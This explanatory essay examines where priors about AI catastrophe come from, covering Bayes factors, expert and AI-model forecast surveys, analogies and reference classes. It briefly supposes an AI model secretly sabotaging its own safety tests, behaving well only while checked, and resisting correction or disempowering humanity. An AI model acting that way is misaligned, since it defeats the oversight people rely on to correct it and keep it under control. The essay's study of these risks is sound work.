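# Where Priors About AI Catastrophe Come From and Whether They Can Be Justified

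## What a prior is and why estimates of AI catastrophe depend on it

A prior probability, or *prior*, is how confident a person is in a claim before taking a particular body of evidence into account. The idea is part of Bayesian probability theory, which treats probabilities as degrees of confidence and gives a rule for changing them when evidence comes in.

Priors matter in arguments about artificial intelligence because people's estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, informally called *P(doom)*, differ widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given 99.99% and Elon Musk around 20%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Counting past cases can't settle the disagreement, since AI has never caused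 a catastrophe on that scale. People who have read the same papers and watched the same incidents still reach very different estimates, partly because they started with very different priors.

### Bayes' rule, and two people who agree about the evidence

A *credence* is a person's degree of confidence that something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.1 means 10%. The credence someone holds before weighing a piece of evidence is the prior, and the one they hold afterwards is the *posterior*. The change from prior to posterior depends on the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

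Suppose the hypothesis is that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and the evidence is news that a laboratory's latest model secretly sabotaged its own safety tests. Someone might think there was a 40% chance of seeing such news by now if the world is heading for catastrophe, and a 4% chance if it isn't. The Bayes factor is the ratio of these probabilities, 40/4 = 10. Only this ratio matters, so if the news was equally likely either way, which gives it a Bayes factor of 1, it shouldn't change anyone's estimate, even if it sounds alarming.

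The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A credence of 50% is odds of 1:1, and a credence of 10% is odds of 1:9. To get the posterior odds, multiply the prior odds by the Bayes factor. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not-}H)}$$

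The odds form of Bayes' rule follows from the more familiar form, P(H|E) = P(E|H)P(H)/P(E). Dividing the equation for H by the same equation for not-H cancels P(E), which is usually the hardest quantity to estimate.

A sceptic with a prior of 0.1% and a worrier with a prior of 50% might agree that the sabotage news has a Bayes factor of 10. The sceptic's odds then rise from 1:999 to 10:999, a credence of 10/1009, or about 1%. The worrier's rise from 1:1 to 10:1, a credence of 10/11, or about 91%. Neither has made a mistake, but the sceptic still thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, while the worrier now thinks it is very likely.

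| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior if the Bayes factor is 10 | Posterior if the Bayes factor is 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1:999 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1:99 | 9.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1:9 | 53% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 1:1 | 91% | 9.1% |

After good news, the worrier's probability of catastrophe is 9.1%, still about nine times the sceptic's 1.0% after bad news. If both see the same evidence and interpret it the same way, the ratio between their odds stays at 999, because Bayes' rule multiplies both sets of odds by the same number. The sceptic would need three independent pieces of evidence, each with a Bayes factor of 10, to reach even odds, and the same evidence would bring the worrier to 99.9%.

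In real disputes, people also disagree about Bayes factors. The worrier may assign a Bayes factor of 10 to evidence that the sceptic assigns 1.2. So different estimates don't prove that two people have different priors, though a large difference in priors is enough to produce different estimates.

### Prior to what?

The sceptic's 0.1% is a prior relative to the sabotage news, but a posterior relative to everything the sceptic had learned before that day. So "the prior on AI catastrophe" has no meaning until the speaker says what is already assumed. Strictly, every probability in the formula should include another term, K, for the background knowledge behind it. K might be what an educated person knew in 1950. It might include the assumption that someone will build machines that outperform people at nearly everything, or detailed knowledge of how today's models behave. Each choice defines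 a different prior, and the numbers need not match.

A prior about AI catastrophe can be easy to misread if it assumes that advanced AI will be developed. For example, a commenter on *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, an essay by AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, wrote that starting from 50% "might not be unreasonable", but meant the risk *given* that somebody develops AI more powerful than humans. If a person with that prior also thinks there is a 20% chance of such AI being developed by 2100, and ignores the risk from weaker systems, their prior without the assumption is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. They could therefore state a prior of either 50% or 10% while holding the same beliefs.

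Vagueness about K also makes it easier to count the same evidence twice. Another commenter on the same essay said that the continued worry of people who have thought hard about AI could easily justify a credence of 10%, which may be right. Suppose a person starts at 1% and gives that worry a Bayes factor of 10, which raises their credence to 9.2%. If they then call 9.2% their "prior", read an article about how worried the experts are, and multiply their odds by 10 again, they reach 50% without having learned anything new.

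### Starting high and starting low

Garfinkel observes that the threats to human survival that most trouble specialists tend to be the hardest to analyse. Climate researchers have models with a fair track record, evidence about past changes in temperature, and precise concepts. Researchers studying misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend) have abstract arguments built on words like "objectives" and "intelligence", some rough analogies, and observations of current systems that may be very unlike future ones. They also have human evolution, but that is a single data point and differs from the AI case in many ways. Garfinkel argues that such evidence can move people only so far from their baseline impression. Most of it has a Bayes factor not very far from 1, so people's estimates depend mostly on their priors.

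A toy model from the same discussion illustrates the mechanism with two slot machines. Each has a 10% chance of being the kind that always pays and a 90% chance of being the kind that never does, and the player can't see the payouts. The first machine has a model number, so the player can call the manufacturer and find out which kind it is. The second has no markings. Most likely, the player soon learns that the first machine never pays, and still gives the second a 10% chance. It is then rational to have higher hopes for the second machine, though the player has learned nothing about it. Similarly, a 10% credence in AI catastrophe could be a starting figure that remains because no evidence has turned up to change it.

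Garfinkel observes that people start from different probabilities of catastrophe. Some seem to start near 50%. He infers this because very worried people often ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone. The question makes sense only if catastrophe is the default and somebody must produce evidence of safety to lower the probability. Others, including Garfinkel, implicitly start low and "feel the need to be argued up". Each camp thinks the other has the burden of proof. When an argument is inconclusive, as most are here, neither camp changes its estimate and each concludes that the other has failed to make its case. Garfinkel adds that it is very unclear how anyone should determine a prior in this case, and even a bit unclear what the word means, so the huge range of estimates is unsurprising.

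In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) describes starting with a low prior. Climate change had long been his main worry, and he admits that he had thought much less about AI. His arguments against extinction by AI were what he calls "layer-1" arguments, the ones that come to mind first and already have standard rejoinders. In January 2025, his main argument was that an AI would have to have wants before it could want to kill us. A low prior of this sort is roughly where a person starts before weighing the evidence.

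Garfinkel suggests that on first hearing a serious case for some threat, it can be reasonable to assign something like a 10% chance that the threat is a major one, while thinking it 90% likely that understanding it better would be reassuring. A commenter objected that, for perhaps 99% of the things that sound alarming at first, they would expect to settle later at a credence of 1%. Even if the remaining 1% turned out to be certain doom, the credence now should be 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 2%. This calculation rests on a theorem of probability that a coherent person's present credence equals the average of the credences they expect to hold after learning more, weighted by how likely each one is. Garfinkel replied that the 10% applies only to the most plausible handful of threats, such as overpopulation as it looked to someone first reading about it in *The Population Bomb*. For the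 collapse of honeybee populations, he would start below 1%. The 10% and 2% figures differ by a factor of five, and the choice between them for AI depends on which past scares it resembles.

### Current estimates, with their definitions and dates

An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe means little without an outcome and a deadline, and it often needs a condition too. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on Twitter that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford, 2026). The post followed a colleague's resignation over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Hubinger's estimate has an outcome and a deadline, but it may also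 be conditional. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports him as saying that current risks are low and that the 10% concerns a future without proper safeguards. If that reading is right, his overall probability of extinction could be lower, depending on how likely he thinks it is that the safeguards will be missing.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, discussed the figure on the BBC the same week. Harford reports that he called 10% "not unreasonable" but said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he also said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. A month earlier, Hinton had told CNN the chance was 10% to 20%, and in that interview he described all such numbers as gut feeling.

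Systematic surveys give lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It polls AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, who are generalists with outstanding records on short-range questions. In the ninth wave, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, a catastrophe meant the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Experts estimated the probability that AI would cause one under each of two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the medians.

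The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun asking AI models such questions. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) takes the median forecast of four leading systems, using nearly the same definition of catastrophe. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the figures for 10 September and the LEAP experts' median forecasts without a specified scenario.

| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe (about 10% of people or more die) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
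|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The AI models' forecasts for 2050 also differ, ranging from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that the models repeat the exercise every week, so their forecasts change. Harford gives AIRO's 2050 figure as under 5% but doubts that trading such numbers is a good way to begin a conversation about policy.

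The LEAP rows show in real data that credences depend on background assumptions. The median for 2100 is five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. Experts' answers can differ this much without contradiction because K includes a different assumption about progress in each case.

The definition of catastrophe affects estimates even more. The same expert panel's median estimate was 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, but 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity. Some surveys use the word "catastrophic" much more loosely. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts put at least a 10% chance on "catastrophic outcomes" within five years in 18 out of 24 areas of risk. Scribner's chart of some of the results shows 12.8% for false information, so those experts were almost certainly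 counting outcomes far less severe than 800 million deaths.

Extinction is the strictest definition of catastrophe. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, described by Rose Hadshar, it meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Permanent loss of human control is a different outcome, since it could happen with few deaths or none. Even careful writers conflate these outcomes. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of a "catastrophic outcome" at 10% to 25%, but the institute's post on AIRO describes his 25% as a chance of human extinction.

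Given these definitions, the gap between Hubinger and the LEAP experts is wider than it looks. If AI kills everyone, it has also killed at least a tenth of people, so if Hubinger's 10% is unconditional, he must give the milder outcome at least a 10% chance by 2036. The median expert gives that outcome a 5% chance by 2050, and that assumes rapid progress.

These numbers are all-things-considered credences, not priors. People formed them after years in the field or, with AIRO, models formed them after searching the web and reading what they found. A prior can only be inferred from them, and people usually don't give enough information to do that. A credence of 10% could come from a prior of 0.1% and evidence with a combined Bayes factor of 111, from a prior of 1% and a factor of 11, or from a prior of 50% and reassuring evidence with a factor of 1/9. Three people with these priors would give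 a survey the same answer, even though the evidence raised the first two people's credences and lowered the third's. If Hinton is right about gut feeling, some respondents have no separate prior to recover, because they formed their estimate in one step and could only reconstruct a prior afterward.

### Four things "justified" can mean

Someone who asks whether a prior on AI catastrophe is justified could be asking any of four things.

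They could be asking whether it is *coherent*, that is, whether it fits with the person's other credences under the laws of probability. Suppose someone gives 10% to AI killing everyone by 2036 but only 5% to AI killing at least a tenth of everyone by then. By their own estimates, they should be willing to buy a ticket for $10 that pays $100 if everyone dies, and to sell a ticket for $5 that pays $100 if at least a tenth do. They would then lose at least $5 whatever happened. If everyone died, the two payouts would cancel out, assuming the bets could still be settled. If at least a tenth died but some people survived, they would owe another $100. Otherwise neither ticket would pay. Coherence is a real requirement but a weak one, and the sceptic at 0.1% and the worrier at 50% both meet it.

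Or they could be asking whether the prior is *supported by evidence*. A prior is supported when the person's background knowledge makes numbers near it reasonable and numbers far from it unreasonable. A commuter who has waited for 200 buses, 20 of them late, has support for a credence of about 10% that the next will be late. A commuter with the same experience and a credence of 50% may be coherent, but the evidence is against them. Evidence can support a range of numbers, since 9% and 11% both seem reasonable for the bus. With AI, it is hard to say what evidence corresponds to the record of 200 buses.

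A much stronger demand is that the prior be *forced on every rational person*, so that anyone with the same evidence who made no error would arrive at the same number. The chance that the top card of a well-shuffled pack is the ace of spades seems to meet this demand, since anyone who gives a number other than 1 in 52 has made an error. *Objective Bayesianism* holds that, in general, evidence and the rules of rationality together fix, or nearly fix, the prior a person should have. *Permissivism* holds that the same evidence can allow more than one rational credence. Suppose a sceptic at 1% and a worrier at 91% share the same background knowledge. At least one of them has made a mistake if objective Bayesianism is right, but both may be blameless if permissivism is right and allows credences that far apart.

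Finally, a prior is *defensible to the public* if the person who holds it can set out grounds that an outsider could inspect without having to trust that person's judgement. A prior can be supported by evidence without meeting this standard. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse but be unable to say which signs prompted the hunch. The nurse's experience with hundreds of earlier patients supports the credence, but a hospital board could not audit it. Public defensibility hardly matters for a private belief, but it matters a good deal when a government relies on someone's estimate to decide whether to restrict a technology.

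Hinton's remarks that September sound contradictory until one separates these meanings. To call 10% "not unreasonable" is to say that the evidence permits that estimate, not that it requires it. To call 1% silly is to say that the evidence rules it out. To say that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate is to admit that there is no method to show a doubter. A person could consistently hold all three views, but they should still explain to the doubter how they excluded 1% without a method for estimating the chance.

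## How analogies set the starting point

People who can't calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe can still compare AI with something more familiar. Those who worry often think of gorillas, whose survival now depends on humans, while those who don't often think of electricity. Either comparison can set a person's prior before they look at any evidence about AI systems, so it matters whether the comparison is good.

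### How an argument by analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument from analogy. A familiar case, the *source*, resembles a less familiar one, the *target*, in some known respects. The source has some further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. This conclusion can be false even if the premises are true.

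Two of the encyclopedia's examples show how much such arguments vary in strength. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that it was reasonable to think other planets might have life, because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, had a chemical structure like morphine's, and it made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it would also relieve pain, and it did.

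The philosopher Mary Hesse's distinction between two kinds of relations explains why Schaumann's argument was better. *Horizontal* relations are resemblances between source and target, such as Earth and Mars each having at least one moon. *Vertical* relations hold within the source, between its features and the outcome. Reid had many horizontal relations but no reason to think that a moon or a daily rotation produces life. Schaumann could suppose that morphine's structure made it a painkiller, and the curled tails suggested that the new drug was acting on the body in the same way.

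Paul Bartha, another philosopher of analogy, also requires the person making the argument to state how the features are linked to the outcome in the source, and then to check that nothing about the target would break that link. Together these ideas give a two-part test. Did the shared features produce the outcome in the source? If so, does the target differ in a way that would stop them from producing it again?

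Philosophers disagree about whether a general test of this kind can ever be complete. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) discusses John Norton's view that it can't, and that each good analogy depends on a particular fact about the two cases. On either view, judging an analogy requires knowing how the outcome in the source case came about, not just that the two cases are alike.

An analogy also differs from a *reference class*, a set of past cases in which the frequency of an outcome can serve as its probability. Suppose chemists had found 50 compounds that curl the tails of mice, and 40 of them relieved pain. The next such compound would then have about an 80% chance of relieving pain, even if nobody knew why. Schaumann had one precedent and a guess about how it worked. One precedent doesn't give a useful frequency, so the strength of his argument depended on the guess.

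### The more intelligent species

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the comparison with gorillas, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the "gorilla problem". In Hesse's layout, it looks like this:

| | Source: gorillas and humans | Target: humans and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | Humans are more intelligent than gorillas | Future AI is more intelligent than humans |
| Outcome | The fate of gorillas depends on humans | The fate of humans would depend on AI |
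| Known difference | Gorillas did nothing to design humans | Humans design AI |

The gorilla analogy raises the prior because it makes loss of control look like the normal outcome for the less intelligent party. It depends on the claim that intelligence gave humans their power over gorillas. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses chimpanzees instead. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, so greater intelligence isn't sufficient for that kind of power. He adds that a single human without education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which suggests that much of humans' power comes from culture and technology.

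A defender of the analogy can replace "more intelligent" with "able to build up technology and cooperate in large groups". Humans have that ability and chimpanzees mostly lack it, which explains why chimpanzees don't dominate mice despite being more intelligent. Advanced AI might have it too, since, as Carlsmith notes, non-human agents could also form groups and invent things. This reply seems right, but it changes the argument. The argument now depends on whether AI systems could run something like an independent civilisation, and a high score on an intelligence test wouldn't establish that.

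The last row of the table is a bigger difficulty for the species analogy. People will control many aspects of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. The analogy therefore can't help us judge whether people will have enough control.

In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines humans who are devoted to ants, though the ants are weaker and less intelligent. The narrator spears an anteater to protect them, caring more about the kill than about personal safety. Later the ants begin dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, and the humans don't know what to do, or even whether they should respond. The story shows that a gap in intelligence doesn't determine what the more intelligent side wants, and that devotion might not be enough to keep the ants alive. Because it is fiction, it can't show that AI is likely to be devoted to humans.

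The gorilla analogy supports a prior on losing control better than it supports a prior on extinction. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that conflicts between agents with different goals, both across species and among human groups, have often settled into balances short of catastrophe. Gorillas are endangered, but they still exist. Setting a prior on extinction would require counting how often dominant species wipe out others.

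### Evolution as a training process

The species analogy assumes that AI will have aims that conflict with ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), often uses evolution to explain why AI might have such aims. Natural selection has no goal, but it favoured genes whose carriers left more descendants, somewhat as training favours model settings that produce high-scoring outputs. Humans can understand what selection favoured, but most don't care about it. If they did, far more men would try to donate to sperm banks. Similarly, an AI might understand what its developers wanted without wanting it too.

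This analogy also raises the prior, and it does fairly well on the first part of the test. Selection acted on results, not motives. It favoured hunger and affection because they led to surviving children in the ancestral environment, and it didn't require a desire to spread genes. Training is largely similar. When developers reward a model for an answer, they reward whatever internal process produced it, and many different processes could have done so.

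The best objection to the second part is that evolution couldn't look ahead, inspect a brain, or notice that an animal had the wrong motives and try again. Developers can choose their training data, test the result and retrain it. On this view, dog breeding is a better analogy, because breeders deliberately selected for temperament and most dogs are friendly to people. The reply is that breeders could recognise a vicious dog, whereas an AI that understood its situation might behave well only while people were checking. This dispute depends on how well developers can detect bad motives in AI, which we can't learn from dog breeding or human evolution.

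Carlsmith calls the analogies between evolution and current machine learning "somewhat sobering", and they justify about that much concern. Even a perfect match would show only that AI systems will want something other than what their makers intended. Anyone arguing that this leads to catastrophe must also show that the systems could win a conflict, so people usually combine the evolution analogy with the gorilla analogy.

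### Technologies that people feared and then absorbed

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control. They reject the comparison with a separate species. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to slow the spread of AI too, which would give people time to find and fix problems. This analogy lowers the prior for catastrophe because it makes gradual adaptation the normal outcome.

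People did adapt to earlier technologies, but it isn't obvious what made that possible. One possible explanation is that they understood the technologies. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk critical of AI alarm, begins in 1945, when physicists preparing the first atomic test wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Their analysis found a satisfactory margin of safety, and they could trust it because the laws of nuclear reactions were simple and fairly well understood. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what an AI much more capable than humans would do, so if people adapted because they understood the technology, the analogy to AI is weak in that respect.

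*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes a large mistake that bomb designers made despite having good physics. They expected the 1954 Castle Bravo test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. The unexpected fallout killed people and seriously irradiated more than a thousand. Castle Bravo still fits the pattern of fear followed by absorption, because the world survived the mistake and could learn from it.

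So a better candidate is that accidents stayed small enough to survive and didn't get worse on purpose. For Carlsmith, the crucial difference is that the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable AI with the wrong aims might try to stop people from correcting it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an AI can do this only if people have given it enough power, and that people can keep limits and monitoring in place. That reply is sensible, but it makes "AI is a normal technology" partly a prediction about how people will deploy AI. Someone who starts with a low prior because AI is normal has already assumed that this prediction is correct.

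### Corporations and states

Comparing AI to corporations can lower the prior for AI catastrophe. Large organisations can do things no individual can, such as designing an airliner or fighting a war. Some pursue profit or power against the interests of the people around them, yet humanity has survived them. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* uses corporations to argue that the standard case for AI catastrophe proves too much, because if superhuman ability combined with bad goals were enough to destroy humanity, corporations should have done it already.

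The obvious reply is that corporations consist of people. Carlsmith argues that human abilities limit corporations and human values guide them in ways that wouldn't apply to a corporation without humans. An employee can refuse an order, leak a document or stop working. Bostrom had earlier denied, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), that corporations are superintelligences. He wrote that they aren't integrated enough to count as a single intellect and that they perform much worse than an individual in many fields.

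The reply succeeds, but it makes the original argument for catastrophe depend on more than superhuman ability and bad goals. The system must also be free of human participants or far more capable than any organisation. Those conditions may hold for some future AI, but they need their own support.

One can also use history to turn this analogy around. The English East India Company was a trading firm that came to rule much of India with a private army. Many of the people it ruled did lose control to a more powerful organisation with its own aims. A person could reasonably lower their prior on extinction and raise their prior on permanent loss of control in response. This is another reason to specify which catastrophe a prior refers to.

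### Surgery or an asteroid

Analogies can also set a starting point by describing the decision. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to writers who compare building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to Russian roulette, and prefers to compare it to risky heart surgery. The patient will soon die without the operation and might die during it, but will gain many years if it succeeds. He argues that everyone alive today is in a similar position, because ageing and disease will kill them unless something changes, and superintelligence might develop the cures.

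His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The second figure assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

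Yudkowsky answered with a parable on X called the "Asteroid of Immortality". As *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* describes it, advanced AI is like an incoming asteroid, and Bostrom's hope of eternal life resembles the reasoning of a cult. The two stories begin from different defaults:

| | Surgery | Asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| Without superintelligence | Everyone now alive dies within decades | Life continues |
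| With superintelligence | Very long lives, if the operation succeeds | Everyone dies |
| Who has to justify their choice | Those who want to wait | Those who welcome the asteroid |

Bostrom treats the risk in his surgery analogy as an input, *x*, and tries values from very low to very high rather than estimating it. But a reader who remembers only the analogy may assume that launching superintelligence is about as risky as a routine bypass operation, which kills at most a few patients in a hundred. The paper gives no reason to think it would be that safe.

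Risky surgery is reasonable when the patient will otherwise die, has agreed to the operation and has no better treatment. Critics have attacked all three parts of the comparison. Although individuals are dying, humanity isn't, and a failed launch would also kill the patient's children. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several commenters proposed other treatments, including anti-ageing research and cryonics (preserving bodies at very low temperature in the hope of reviving them). In a post that thezvi quotes in *AI #156 Part 2*, Yudkowsky also recommended cryonics, and said that gambling with the lives of the neighbours' children at a 96% risk was selfish and evil.

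Bostrom replied that the paper considers only the interests of people who already exist, and that he wouldn't endorse this as the correct view overall. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to launch later, but thought it had been slow so far. With these replies he defended the model as an exercise, but conceded that the surgery comparison leaves out much of what people care about when deciding whether to build superintelligence.

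An asteroid of that size is deadly because of its mass and speed, and astronomers can calculate its path, but no equivalent calculation shows that superintelligence will be deadly. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states as the view of its research scientists that smarter-than-human AI, if developed this decade, will result in "an unprecedented catastrophe". If that is true, the asteroid is a fair comparison, but the parable can't be evidence for it, because anyone who accepts the comparison has already accepted that superintelligence will kill them. Unlike an asteroid, superintelligence is something people can decide not to build, which favours Yudkowsky's policy.

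The choice of story can also affect how people interpret news. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* describes a hypothetical new model that finds many security flaws. Someone with the asteroid in mind might conclude that AI is advancing faster than people can control it. Someone with the surgery in mind might expect the scare to lead to regulation before anything worse happens. They would give the event Bayes factors on opposite sides of 1, so their estimates would move further apart.

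### A mechanism to look for, but no number

Calling a hypothesis "plausible" can mean that it has some degree of probability or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, only that it deserves investigation. Analogies are much better at showing that a hypothesis deserves investigation than that it is probable. Darwin thought the analogy with breeding domestic animals made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He then checked whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts.

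The AI analogies can also suggest what to investigate. Evolution gives researchers a reason to check whether trained systems acquire aims that their developers didn't intend. Earlier technologies raise the question of whether people can still correct a system after an accident, and corporations raise the question of what happens when no employee can refuse. Researchers can look for each of these mechanisms in AI itself, and what they find will be better evidence than the original resemblance.

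These analogies don't determine a value for the prior. Two people could both accept the evolution analogy and still start at 5% and 60%, because they disagree about how much it matters that developers can test and retrain AI systems. Averaging several analogies doesn't help either, because anyone could lower the average by adding aviation to the list, or raise it by adding another ape species that humans have endangered, without learning anything about AI.

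Carlsmith thought the chimpanzee comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". He based his estimate instead on the probabilities he assigned to six premises about how AI might permanently disempower humanity. In 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. A year later he raised it to above 10%, though the chimpanzee comparison had not become any stronger.

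## Reference classes and base rates

Unlike a single analogy, a reference class can supply a number to start from, the *base rate*, which is how often the outcome occurs within the class. Psychologists call forecasting from base rates the *outside view*. The *inside view* is forecasting from the details of the case itself, such as how an AI system works and who controls it.

### Why start from past cases

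In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes assembling a team in Israel in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgement and decision-making. After about a year, each member privately estimated how much longer the draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox had just given roughly the same estimate as everyone else, but he said that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also rated this team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway, and the book took eight more years.

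Past cases were the better guide because their outcomes reflected setbacks that nobody had planned for. Divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies slowed the team down. Each was too unlikely to put in a plan, but a long project nearly always runs into some of them. Kahneman advises starting with a *baseline prediction*, which uses only the category a case belongs to, and then adjusting for what is special about the case. He admits that Fox's figures were accurate by luck, and says the method works only if the forecaster has chosen the class properly.

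Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association encouraged planners in 2005 to use reference class forecasting alongside traditional methods. Philip Tetlock found that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and adjust it. This is good evidence for the method where forecasters have many similar cases and later find out whether they were right, but forecasters of AI catastrophe lack both the cases and the feedback.

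### The reference class problem

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that Anna, who is 22 and drives a Volvo, will have an accident this year. The rate is 4% for drivers in her city, 9% for drivers under 25 and 2% for Volvo owners. All three frequencies are correct, but the insurer needs one probability. The *reference class problem* is that a case belongs to many classes, and its probability seems to depend on which one we pick.

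The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest reference class with reliable statistics. For an insurer estimating Anna's risk of an accident, that might be Volvo owners under 25. If the insurer has records of only 12 such people, though, a single accident changes the rate by about eight percentage points. The members of a narrower class resemble the new case more closely, but there are fewer of them. For AI, the most relevant class would be things that belong to several broad classes at once, such as dangerous inventions and newly dominant species, and there are no past examples.

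Many philosophers considered this a fatal problem for frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency. Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the rival views have it as well:

- On the classical view, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which something happens, so somebody has to decide how to divide up the cases.
- On the propensity view, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, so somebody has to decide which of Anna's circumstances are part of the set-up.
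- On the logical view, it is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, and the answer again changes with the description of Anna in the evidence.
- Subjectivists, who say that a probability is a credence, face the problem as soon as they require credences to match frequencies.

Some versions of these views avoid the reference class problem. A subjectivist who permits any coherent credence would let the insurer choose 4% or 90%. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why a probability should guide anyone's decisions. So he claims only that every *informative* interpretation has the problem.

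Hájek's own solution is to treat conditional probability as basic. Anna has one probability of an accident given that she is under 25 and another given that she owns a Volvo, and there is no further fact about her "real" probability. He concedes that this doesn't settle which one the insurer should use. The prior on AI catastrophe likewise depends on the background knowledge K, and someone still has to decide how to describe AI.

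### A worked case: mammoths, apes and AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected base rates that might apply to superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI). As far as he knew, nobody had tried this before. The reference class he trusted most was species that were much more capable than those around them.

About 50% of megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out soon after humans arrived. If AI is to humans as humans were to mammoths, that suggests a 50% prior on human extinction. But humans aren't the only intelligent species, and Freitas-Groff knew of no other ape that had driven other species to extinction. He therefore divided the 50% among the eight living species of great ape, which gives 6.25%. Dividing it among about 450 primate species gives 0.11%. He also tried counting genera (groups of closely related species) instead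 of species.

| Share of megafauna that died out | Humans alone | Average per great ape | Average per primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting species | 50% | 6.25% (÷ 8) | 0.11% (÷ 450) |
| Counting genera | 67% | 16.8% (÷ 4) | 0.93% (÷ 72) |

The 6.25% is the product of two probabilities. If AI's character is drawn at random from the eight great apes, AI has a 1 in 8 chance of being like humans. If humanity's fate is drawn at random from the megafauna, humanity has a 1 in 2 chance of dying out. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 16.

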